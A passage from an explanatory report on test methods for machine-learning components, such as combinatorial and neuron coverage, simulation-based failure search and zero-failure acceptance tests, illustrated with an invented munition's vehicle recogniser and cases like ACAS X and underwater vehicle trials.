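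Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, one with digits at 15 degrees only and one with digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They trained a network on each and tested both on 30,000 digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The wider set cut the number of test images with uncovered pairs from 1,337 to 232, and accuracy on the covered images was 85% instead of 75%. But the wider set was a third larger and included one of the test angles, so its better coverage may not explain the improvement.

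Retraining worked less well than it had with the satellite images. Fine-tuning the upright network only on rotated images with uncovered pairs did not improve it, and mixing 50 or 100 of these images into a random sample made it worse. Sampling more loosely, from any map region that contained an uncovered image, helped.

### Other tests of coverage as a guide

Cody and Freeman examined whether coverage can warn of errors in six public tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and cars. They compared what share of the combinations in the training data appeared among correctly classified items and among misclassified ones. A large difference would mean that coverage carries information about errors. They then repeated the comparison after metric learning, which remaps the data so that items of different classes lie further apart. This widened the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, made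 no significant change in five and narrowed it in three, all on the rice data.

Those results are probably better than a user would get in the field, because Cody and Freeman built the maps with the labels of the test items, which a user would not have. Group size may also explain some of the difference, since the misclassified items were usually the smaller group, and a small group contains fewer combinations whatever caused the errors.

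In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) used coverage to choose which items people should label next. One method picked the items with the most combinations missing from the labelled data. It beat random choice on only two of six datasets when tested with the classifier used during selection. A second method multiplied the number of missing combinations by the classifier's uncertainty, and it beat random choice on five. When the researchers trained a different, better-performing type of classifier on the labelled data, the second method was the only one that never did worse than random choice, with gains of 0.1% to 6.3%. The datasets were small tables, such as tic-tac-toe positions, and the researchers left neural networks for later work.

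The usefulness of a coverage figure depends on the choice of factors. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides that share the title of the 2022 digits paper, describe an experiment for choosing them. They used RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft. For each combination, they trained a detector from scratch without it and compared performance on test images that did and did not contain it. They measured precision (the share of detections that are real aircraft) and recall (the share of aircraft that the detector finds). Withholding types of terrain or hours of the day clearly affected both, with p-values below 0.003. The evidence for an effect of image resolution was weaker, and the angle of view had no detectable effect. Season appeared to affect only recall, but the p-value of 0.038 is weak evidence because ten comparisons have about a 40% chance of producing at least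 one false alarm.

The slides propose using such results to help a sponsor whose model was trained in the desert and whose next mission is in the Arctic. A coverage tool would show whether to use the model, switch to another or collect more images, and would alert a human overseer when the model operates in a coverage gap.

### Whether the rule holds for learned functions

Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, argue that combinatorial testing suits learned components because accidents tend to involve several conditions at once. In one of their examples, a camera failed to recognise a white truck because of both the truck's colour and its background. This is a good reason to test combinations, but it doesn't show that testing combinations of only a few factors is enough.

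In a learned function, many small effects can add up. Suppose the recogniser's score for the right answer is ahead by 1.0, and that rain, dusk, trees, mud, smoke and distance each reduce the lead by 0.3. Any three of them leave a lead of 0.1, but any four produce an error, and a pairwise covering array may never put four of them in the same test. For a vehicle that starts with a lead of only 0.5, two would be enough. The number of factors behind a failure therefore depends on the size of the initial lead, not on how many conditions a programmer would put into one decision. NIST counted how many factors it takes to make software fail, but none of the experiments above did this for learned components, so the rule is still an assumption for recognisers.

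One test per combination is also less informative for a recogniser than for code. The faulty fuze program fails every time the battery is cold and the launch is low, but a recogniser that fails in half of its encounters in rain at dusk will pass a single test there half the time. With 95% confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. DataEval, a software library for examining datasets, has a stricter definition of coverage. It maps images by similarity and, by default, counts an image as covered only if it has at least 20 neighbours. Even 20 independent successes in rain at dusk would leave failure rates of up to 14% possible at the same confidence level.

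Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), from Virginia Tech and NIST, point out that repetition also matters in training, because a model learns a combination from many examples and a single one may have no effect. In their pilot study on one public dataset, when some combinations were much more frequent than others, performance fell in some cases and rose in others. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it.

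Work from 2026 has begun to examine failures as well as coverage. *TestifAI* (2026) criticises earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning because they seek diverse inputs but do not predict how interactions affect a model's behaviour. *M³-Test* (2026) runs a complete library of tests on models that answer questions about images, then checks which failures a reduced set would have missed. Running the same check on a military recogniser, varying a few factors in a simulator, would give direct evidence on whether testing pairs or triples of factors is enough.

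### Bins, missing records and impossible combinations

Testers have to divide continuous factors into bins before they can count combinations. If heights from 200 to 1,000 metres are split into three equal bins, the middle one runs from about 467 to 733 metres. A test at 500 metres would cover that bin but miss the band of failure imagined earlier, between 550 and 650 metres. Finer bins make a test in that band more likely, but six factors with ten bins each have 1,500 value pairs, which take at least 100 tests to cover. Coverage figures based on different bins are not comparable, and a supplier could improve its score just by merging bins.

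The way testers split conditions into factors also changes the guarantee, as *M³-Test* points out. If light rain, heavy rain, light fog and heavy fog are four levels of one factor, a pairwise array has to include heavy rain at dusk. Splitting them into two factors, weather type and intensity, may reduce the number of tests, but heavy rain at dusk then becomes a three-way combination that a pairwise array can leave out.

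An image with no weather record can't count towards any combination that involves weather. Teams can calculate substitutes from the pixels, as in the satellite study, or use regions of an autoencoder's map. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes CIT4DNN, which covers combinations of such regions, and LV-CIT, which covers combinations of labels in images with several objects. These methods need no weather records, but their gaps are harder to act on, because a planner who reads that region 17 is empty, rather than that there are no images of rain at dusk, doesn't know what to photograph. Lanus and Freeman caution that leaving out a factor that matters, or including one that doesn't, can make the coverage figure misleading.

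Testers leave impossible combinations, such as snow at 35 °C, out of the total. Critics of coverage measures argue that most combinations a computer can list would never appear in natural images. Cody and colleagues reply that comparing two real datasets avoids this problem because it involves only combinations that occur in at least one of them.

A combination that testers cannot try still belongs on the list of combinations to cover if the munition may meet it in war. Suppose the test range bans flights in rain at dusk. Test 110 drops out of the four-test array, and the other two pairs it covered (rain in a village and dusk in a village) now need a test each, 100 and 010. The resulting five tests cover 11 of the 12 pairs, or 92%. If the testers struck rain at dusk off the list as invalid, the same five tests would score 100%.

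## Coverage measured inside the network, and the tests it guides

Combinatorial coverage depends on a record of the conditions in each image, which is often missing. Testers can instead record what happens inside the network during a test, much as software testers record which lines of code ran. Code coverage itself doesn't help, because a few inputs can run all of a network's code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that ten random inputs executed every line in each of the 15 networks they tested. They proposed counting the neurons (the network's units) that a test activates.

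### Counting active neurons

A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a test set T and a network with neurons N, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

Suppose the toy recogniser from the first section now has a hidden layer of three neurons, which take engine heat h and length l:

A = max(0, h − 0.4), B = max(0, l − 0.4), C = max(0, 0.8 − h − l).

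The toy network computes score = 2A + 2B − C − 1 and classifies an object as military if the score is above zero. A tank with h = l = 0.9 gives A = B = 0.5 and C = 0, so it scores 1.0. A small civilian car with h = 0.2 and l = 0.3 activates only C and scores −1.3. Both classifications are correct. If a neuron counts as covered when its activation exceeds zero, the tank alone covers 2/3 of the neurons, and the two tests together cover 100%. But a civilian truck with h = l = 0.7 scores 0.2, so the network misclassifies it as military. The truck activates the same neurons as the tank, so adding it to the tests would not raise coverage.

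In real networks, too, a few training inputs can achieve full coverage (Sun, Huang and colleagues, *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). But coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.75. In their three networks for handwritten digits, ten images then covered at most a third of the neurons, and all 10,000 test images together covered between 58% and 84%.

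### Finer counts

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and defines five coverage criteria, three of which use that range.

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Each of k equal sections of every neuron's training range | Sections reached / (k × neurons) |
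| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs below and above the training range | Ends exceeded / (2 × neurons) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Outputs above the training range | Neurons that exceed it / neurons |
| Top-k neuron coverage | A place among the k highest outputs in a layer | Neurons that get one / neurons |
| Top-k neuron patterns | New combinations of top-k neurons across the layers | Number of different combinations |

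If each neuron in the toy example ranged from 0 to 0.6 in training and k is 3, the tank and the car reach six of the nine sections. The misclassified truck reaches two more, so a tester looking for unreached sections might find the failure, but that would take some luck. An armoured car with h = 0.75 and l = 0.65 reaches the same two sections and is classified correctly, and after that test the truck would add no coverage.

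Ma and colleagues measured coverage on digit networks with 10,000 ordinary test images, then added 10,000 images altered to fool the network. In a network of 148 neurons, images altered by one method raised neuron boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially means a higher chance of finding defects. However, the second test set included the first, so its coverage could not have been lower. Adding 10,000 more ordinary images would have been a fairer comparison. Images altered by another method left strong activation coverage unchanged at 13.5%. Pattern counts have a different problem in large networks. In ResNet-50, which has about 94,000 neurons, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns, so the pattern count reflected little besides the number of photographs.

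### Pairs of neurons

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the strict aviation rule described earlier, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Sun and colleagues, three of whom worked at the British defence laboratory Dstl, adapted it to networks. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron is the only one in its layer that switches on or off between the tests, and the later neuron switches too. The score is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover.

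In the toy example, two vehicles with l = 0.8, one with h = 0.9 and the other with h = 0.3, form such a pair of tests. Only A switches between them, and the score changes sign, from 0.8 to −0.2. Three variants of the criterion replace the switch in the earlier neuron, the later one, or both with a change of a chosen size.

Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit networks and covered between 87% and 100% of the pairs. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, which are nearly identical images that get different labels. Their program also minimised the difference between the two images, so these figures don't show how much the coverage criterion contributed. The method also requires a lot of computation. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) gives the amount as proportional to |S| × (|S| − 1) × m² for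 |S| tests and m neurons. With 10,000 tests and 1,000 neurons, that is about 10¹⁴ steps.

### Distance from the training data

Counting also discards how unusual an output was. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare the full list of neuron outputs for a new image, called its activation trace, with the traces of the training images. One of their measures estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one and defines surprise as −log(density). The other is a ratio of distances,

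DSA = distₐ / dist_b,

where distₐ runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the class the network has chosen, and dist_b runs from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. If the toy's training data were just the tank and the car, the truck's trace (0.3, 0.3, 0) would lie 0.28 from the tank's, and the tank's would lie 0.77 from the car's. The truck's surprise would be 0.37.

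To score a whole test set, testers divide the range of surprise values from zero to a chosen limit into equal buckets and calculate the share that contain at least one test. They need the limit because a picture of random noise could be extremely surprising but irrelevant. Surprise values separated adversarial images from ordinary ones well, and almost perfectly for digits. This is useful for detecting tampering, but it does not show that test sets with high surprise coverage expose more natural failures. The calculation is also slow, because the number of distances grows with the square of the amount of data. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cut the time by up to 97% and reproduced parts of the original results on digits.

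### Fuzzing, and tests without labels

Fuzz testing feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. Coverage-guided fuzzing starts with a pool of ordinary images, called seeds. The fuzzing program picks an image from the pool, alters it slightly, such as by blurring or darkening it, and runs the network on the result. If the altered image produces a new internal state, such as a value in a part of some neuron's range that no earlier image reached, the program adds it to the pool and can alter it further. *RobOT* (2021) describes DeepHunter, a fuzzer that picks seeds at random and uses the *DeepGauge* criteria to decide which altered images to keep.

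Nobody has labelled the altered images, so the tester needs another test oracle. Sun and colleagues assume that an image very close to a labelled one should get the same label. Differential testing compares several networks built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. *DeepXplore* combines this with neuron coverage. It starts from an image that all the networks place in class c, picks one network at random and changes the image step by step to increase

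(the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron not yet active).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. Because the expression is differentiable, the program can calculate which change to the pixels raises it fastest. Restrictions keep the images realistic, for example by allowing only changes in brightness. In one case a driving network correctly steered left, but on a slightly darker version of the same picture it steered right, into a guardrail. Differential testing needs at least two networks, and it misses any error they all make. Recognisers trained on the same photographs may well share errors.

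Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester chooses a change that should not affect the answer and checks that it doesn't. Suppose the invented munition's camera points straight down. Rotating a frame by 90 degrees then gives roughly the view from an aircraft on a different heading, and the recogniser should still call a civilian truck civilian. The testers rotate 1,000 frames, each showing one vehicle, and the answer changes in 30 of them. One of the two answers must be wrong each time, so the testers have found 30 errors without labelling any frames. The test would miss a civilian truck that the recogniser calls military at both angles. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues emphasise, choosing suitable changes takes knowledge of the domain. For instance, darkening a frame should not change the answer as long as the vehicle is still visible.

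### Whether coverage predicts failures

*DeepXplore* contains some of the first evidence against neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues ran their search with and without the coverage term in three trials, each starting from 2,000 digit images. The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and lowered the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%, in one trial from 871 to 776. They argued that a raw count is a poor measure because many disagreements can have the same cause, and that the coverage term made the images 7% to 30% more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average pixel difference between each generated image and its seed, so the increase shows that the search altered the images more, not that it found more kinds of error.

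In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing neural networks. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports that this work cast doubt on raising coverage as a meaningful aim when generating tests. Other researchers looked for correlations between coverage and the robustness or quality of networks. In a 2023 review, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported that later studies had found limited or no correlation between neuron coverage and the adequacy of a test set, and that generating tests to raise coverage does not improve the test set and sometimes produces unrealistic inputs. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

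The toy network suggests why the link is weak. The tank and the truck activate the same neurons but have different correct answers, and the network's mistake depends on the sum of the outputs.

### Layer-wise criteria and the 2026 critique

Supporters of internal coverage have mostly responded with better measures. The best known is NLC, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023. They argued that thresholds and sections misrepresent continuous outputs, and that neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion should describe the distribution of a whole layer's outputs. For a layer of m neurons,

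NLC = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons i and j over the test set, and the total is the sum over all layers. A higher value means that the tests produced more widely spread outputs. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the earlier criteria.

Jinhan Kim, the lead author of the surprise adequacy paper, and four others disputed this in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026). They show that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the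 final value is 100 if the tens come first and 62.5 if the fives do. In experiments, the order changed NLC by up to 10.42%. A supplier could therefore improve a reported figure just by rearranging the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence that NLC works better. Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets by their presumed diversity and checked whether each criterion reproduced the ranking, which assumes that coverage and diversity are the same thing. Kim and colleagues still consider NLC useful for guiding automatic test generation. That seems a reasonable use of internal coverage in general, since a confirmed failure is informative even if the coverage figure that led to it is not. They also mention a more promising alternative, input domain coverage, which does not examine the inside of the network under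 test. It applies combinatorial testing to features that an autoencoder extracts from the inputs, and it has shown a strong correlation with fault detection.

### Official guidance

It is unclear whether any aviation or military authority accepts neuron coverage, or the neuron-based version of MC/DC, as evidence about a learned component. The 2018 paper had co-authors from Dstl, which shows that British defence researchers were interested, but it did not set a standard. The US Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems summarises its new approaches as early involvement of testers, formal methods, testable requirements and closer work with the people who plan how a system will be used. The summary does not mention neuron coverage, but this is only weak evidence of the Department's position.

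An authority has good reasons to be cautious. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that test adequacy for machine learning is still at an early stage, and they fault surprise adequacy for ignoring the environment a system will operate in. Neuron coverage has the same gap, since a figure of 80% for the munition's recogniser would not show whether the tests included rain at dusk.

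## Scenario search: using simulation to look for failures

In a scenario search, testers run a component in a simulator and use each result to choose the next test, working towards the conditions in which the component fails. Designed experiments and covering arrays, by contrast, fix the list of tests before the first one runs. Coverage-guided fuzzing also uses results to choose new tests, but it varies single images, while a scenario search varies the whole situation, including how the truck, the weather and the weapon change over time.

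### The search loop

Suppose the munition's testers want to know when its recogniser misclassifies a civilian truck as a military vehicle. They describe each scenario by two parameters, rain r and darkness d, each from 0 to 1. The simulator renders the camera's view, passes the frames to the recogniser and moves the munition accordingly. To score the run, the testers subtract the recogniser's score for "military" from its score for "civilian" in each frame. The smallest difference in the encounter is the safety margin m, and a negative margin means the recogniser got at least one frame wrong. An algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next scenario, and the loop repeats until the search finds a failure or the computing time runs out.

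Engineers call this kind of search falsification. Its simplest objective is

minimise m(x) over all permitted scenarios x.

Suppose that, unknown to the testers, m = 0.9 − 0.2r − 0.2d − 0.8rd. An algorithm that raises one parameter at a time, and keeps any change that lowers the margin, might proceed like this:

| Run | Rain | Darkness | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
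| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.30 |

The first four runs all pass, so a pass-or-fail score would not have guided the algorithm's search. The margin shows that each run came closer to failure than the one before.

An algorithm that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a scenario that is better than similar ones and miss an even better one elsewhere. Simulated annealing reduces that risk by sometimes accepting a worse scenario, mostly early in the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out another weakness of such methods, which ignore the order of events within a scenario.

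A rapidly exploring random tree builds scenarios step by step. It starts from one initial situation, then repeatedly picks a random target situation, finds the nearest situation already in the tree and simulates a short step from there towards the target. In *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT*, a focused version of this search found several times more crashes than a random strategy, and it found collisions for every path planner tested. The search depends on a measure of distance, but Lee and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define one for situations that mix variables of different types and scales, such as metres, degrees and kinds of weather.

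Reinforcement learning does not need such a distance. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) uses it to discover complex hostile manoeuvres by other road users, and judges search methods by the diversity and quality of the failures they find as well as by speed. Diversity matters because a search can easily return many versions of the same mistake.

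### Estimating the margin between tested points

A simulated mission may last hours, and some autonomy software cannot run faster than real time. A surrogate model helps the search algorithm get more information from each run. It is a statistical estimate of the score, fitted to the runs so far, and is fast enough to compute that the algorithm can evaluate it thousands of times between simulations.

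A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. For any untested scenario x, it gives an expected margin μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) that grows with distance from the tested points. A search for failures might then run the scenario with the lowest value of

μ(x) − 2σ(x).

If scenario A has an expected margin of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.05, its value is 0.10. Scenario B, with an expected margin of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.25, has a value of −0.20. The algorithm runs B first, although B's expected margin is higher, because B is so uncertain that it could well be a failure.

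### Searching for boundaries: the Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help American test ranges choose a few live tests for unmanned vehicles. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, write that it searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. The argument for this is that people learn little from a live test when they already know how it will end. Two nearly identical scenarios with different results also give a clue to the cause. In the example above, the boundary in full rain lies at a darkness of 0.7, so a pair at 0.69 and 0.71 would be ideal.

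The 2017 version fits a Gaussian process to the scores and runs the scenarios with the highest value of

|slope of μ(x)|ᵍ × σ(x)ᵛ,

where g and v set the balance between steep regions and unexplored ones. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, replaced this with a faster formula based on the nearest completed runs. For pass-or-fail results it is

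uᵍ × Dᵛ,

where u is the share of pairs among those runs that have different results, and D is their mean distance from x. With four neighbours, two passes and two failures, u is 4/6, or 0.67. If the mean distance is 0.10 and both exponents are 1, the scenario scores 0.067. At a mean distance of 0.02 it would score only 0.013, since the runs already there have mapped the boundary well.

Mullins compared the methods on artificial functions with known boundaries. The table gives the number of runs each method needed to find 90% of the boundary.

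| Method | Two inputs | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Space-filling design | 1,100 | 26,200 |
| Gaussian process | 600 | 21,300 |
| Nearest neighbours | 500 | 12,100 |

The searches beat the space-filling design, but adding one input still multiplied the effort required by the best method by 24. In the nearest-neighbour formula, if all the neighbours passed, u is zero and so is the score, however far away they are. The search may therefore make no later runs in a small pocket of failures that the first random runs missed. Reserving some runs to cover the whole space reduces this risk, and the APL team did this before its sea trials.

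Those trials took place in November 2017 at the US Navy's undersea test range at Keyport, Washington. The team generated 150,000 scenarios for a small underwater vehicle, 30,000 of them by global sampling, and about 123,000 ran successfully. The vehicle had to reach waypoints, survey areas and surface to transmit data within a time window, while avoiding forbidden zones and keeping enough battery to return. Only 24 runs in the water were possible at the range, so the team picked five boundary pairs. It also simulated 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario to see what else might happen under similar conditions.

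The tidal data bore almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulated one. Mullins writes in one place that it was faster and in another that it was slower. Two of the five pairs reproduced the simulated behaviour, though weather limited one to a single run of each scenario. In a third, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as predicted but then followed a different path. In the other two, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team changed the time window or the starting battery charge.

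Mullins counts all five as successes, because the search or the slight variations had predicted every behaviour seen in the water. This standard is generous because a prediction that allows several outcomes is easier to meet. The trials show that the boundaries existed outside the simulator, though not always where the simulator had predicted. They are not evidence about learned components, because APL engineers wrote the vehicle's decision rules and made them poor so that there would be boundaries to find.

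Random variation between runs also makes the boundary between passing and failing harder to locate. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, ran each of 40,000 scenarios ten times with randomly varying ocean currents and navigation error. As they increased the navigation error, the zone of uncertain results widened until the whole test space counted as boundary. To solve this, they looked for jumps in continuous measures, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, instead of changes between pass and fail. These boundaries stayed in place even when the error was so large that the vehicle consistently missed its targets. It would also be useful to distinguish a change in the munition's decisions from a navigation error that spoils a sound decision, because the two need different repairs.

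### Adaptive stress testing: the most likely path to failure

Minimising the margin tends to lead to extreme scenarios. A driver can always swerve into oncoming traffic at the last moment, and no system in the other car could prevent the crash. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed, looks for the failure that is most likely to happen. A scenario is a series of disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, such as gusts or turns by another vehicle, and a probability model gives the likelihood p of each in the situation s at that moment. The aim is to

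maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, provided that the path ends in failure.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the disturbances. At each step, its reward is the log-probability of the chosen disturbance, log p(x | s), which is close to zero for ordinary events and strongly negative for rare ones. At the end of the run, it receives a fixed bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the miss distance (how far the run was from failing). Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total reward, as long as the bonus is large enough.

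Suppose one path to a false declaration needs a gust with a probability of 0.001, while another needs three milder events with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, for a joint probability of 0.004. Leaving out the ordinary steps, the first path scores −6.9 and the second −5.5. A harmless path with a probability of 0.5 and a miss distance of 0.4 scores −1.1, so it would beat both if there were no bonus for failure. A failure bonus of 100 raises the first two scores to 93.1 and 94.5, and the algorithm chooses the path with the three mild events.

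Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances and returns most often to promising branches. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the estimated reward of the branch, N the number of visits to the fork, n the number of visits to the branch and c a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

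### The ACAS X results

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It gave Lee and colleagues prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they could not read, so they let the algorithm choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always replay the same encounter, so the method needs no access to the system's internal state, and any failure it finds is repeatable.

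A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A differential version of the search ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded cases where one system failed and the other did not.

| Search | Starting encounters | Encounters with a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
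| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

Plain random simulation found no near collisions when given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters. In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, and none gained height relative to the others. The developers already knew of that fault and were working on it. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case.

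The differential search would suit a retrained recogniser. Testers could run the old and new versions side by side and look for encounters in which only the new one fails, which is close to what Directive 3000.09 requires after a change. The search treats the system as a black box, so the same procedure would apply to a neural network, although ACAS X is not one.

### What a result means

A single failure found by search disproves the claim that the system never fails in simulation, and anyone with the seeds can replay it. It does not show how often the system fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three different tasks.

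A search can produce a much higher failure rate than random encounters do. In the ACAS X search, the algorithm found some path to a near collision, however rare, from 18% of its two-aircraft starting points. A later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of that, in nearly six million random encounters based on the same model of American air traffic. Similarly, 57% of the Keyport scenarios broke a safety rule, but the search had concentrated on scenarios near boundaries. Statisticians can correct for this bias only if they know how strongly the algorithm favoured each scenario.

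A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, in the other 82 encounters either no path led to a near collision or the algorithm missed one that did. Unlike a hundred random encounters without a failure, a hundred search steps without one would not put some upper limit on the failure rate, because the algorithm did not draw them from the mix of encounters expected in use. The result is still useful if the same search, with the same budget, has found faults that engineers planted in the system. Without such a check, the search may have found nothing only because it was weak.

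### Scenarios with many parameters

Mullins also tested a longer underwater mission with 18 parameters. Testing every combination of three values per parameter would take 387 million runs. He submitted a million runs for each of two methods. One was a space-filling design, and the other was a search that first estimates how much each parameter affects the results, then shrinks the ranges of the unimportant ones. On an artificial function with up to ten irrelevant inputs added, shrinking the ranges limited the loss of precision to about 15%, compared with about 90% without it.

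The gain on the 18-parameter mission was smaller. The search found more of the rare types of boundary, but its runs were on average only about 10% closer to a boundary than those of the space-filling design. Mullins equates a gap of 0.01 on the normalised scale with moving a small obstacle 457 metres. Two "neighbouring" scenarios may therefore differ in several substantial ways, which makes it harder to isolate the cause of a failure.

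Testers can also drop parameters. Before the sea trials, the APL team removed three small obstacles, and with them six parameters, because the obstacles seldom changed the vehicle's behaviour. That is reasonable for planning a few live tests, but a parameter that seldom affects behaviour may still contribute to a rare failure.

### Simulator errors and implausible scenarios

Some failures occur only in the simulator. If simulated rain looks like white stripes, a search may find that the stripes make the recogniser output "military", and then use its remaining runs on them. Testers usually treat each failure as a lead and try to reproduce it with real images or in a live test, as the APL team did at Keyport. Accreditation addresses whether a simulator can be trusted in general.

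A search cannot find failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out, and these missed failures are harder to notice than failures that occur only in simulation. The ACAS X simulations assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay, so they could not reveal a near collision caused by radar error or by a pilot who ignored the system. The simulations also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful, and Lee and colleagues concluded that sudden aggressive manoeuvres would be even rarer in practice than their model predicted.

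Adaptive stress testing tries to avoid absurd scenarios by ranking failures by likelihood, but the ranking is only as good as the probability model. The ACAS X model of two-aircraft encounters came from a large body of radar data on American airspace, and no comparable record exists of how an enemy will behave towards a new munition. An enemy will also seek out the conditions in which the recogniser fails, however rare they are in peacetime, so a search that penalises rare events may rank the most relevant scenarios near the bottom. Testers could apply the likelihood term only to weather and civilian traffic, and let the algorithm choose enemy actions freely within physical limits. The Department of Defense autonomy guidebook lists adversarial testing separately from automated outlier search and boundary testing, so a test plan can include all three.

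## Statistical acceptance tests: how many trials support a pass

A scenario search can show that a component fails, but not how often it will fail in use. Testers use acceptance tests to check the failure rate. They sample trials from the conditions they expect in use, count the failures, and accept the component only if the count is within a limit set beforehand. A pass supports a statistical claim such as the one in the munition's specification, that the recogniser mistakes a civilian truck for a military vehicle in at most 1% of encounters.

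### The zero-failure test

The simplest plan allows no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate of at most p with confidence C, testers need enough trials that a component exactly at the limit would rarely get through:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1% and a confidence of 95%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is roughly 3/p, where p is the failure limit. A limit of one failure in a million would therefore need about three million trials, which is too many for direct testing.

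The 95% means that a component with a true rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a component that passed has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose that of every 100 recognisers suppliers submit, 90 have a rate just over 1% and 10 have a rate of 0.1%. On average, four or five of the bad ones and seven of the good ones will pass, so more than a third of the accepted recognisers will be bad.

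A plan that allows one failure has to include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C.

If one failure is allowed, the munition needs at least 473 trials. Allowing two failures takes 628 trials, and allowing three takes 773. The testers must choose the plan before they start. If they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 473 when they see one failure and pass the recogniser if there are no more, a recogniser with a true failure rate of 1% has two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

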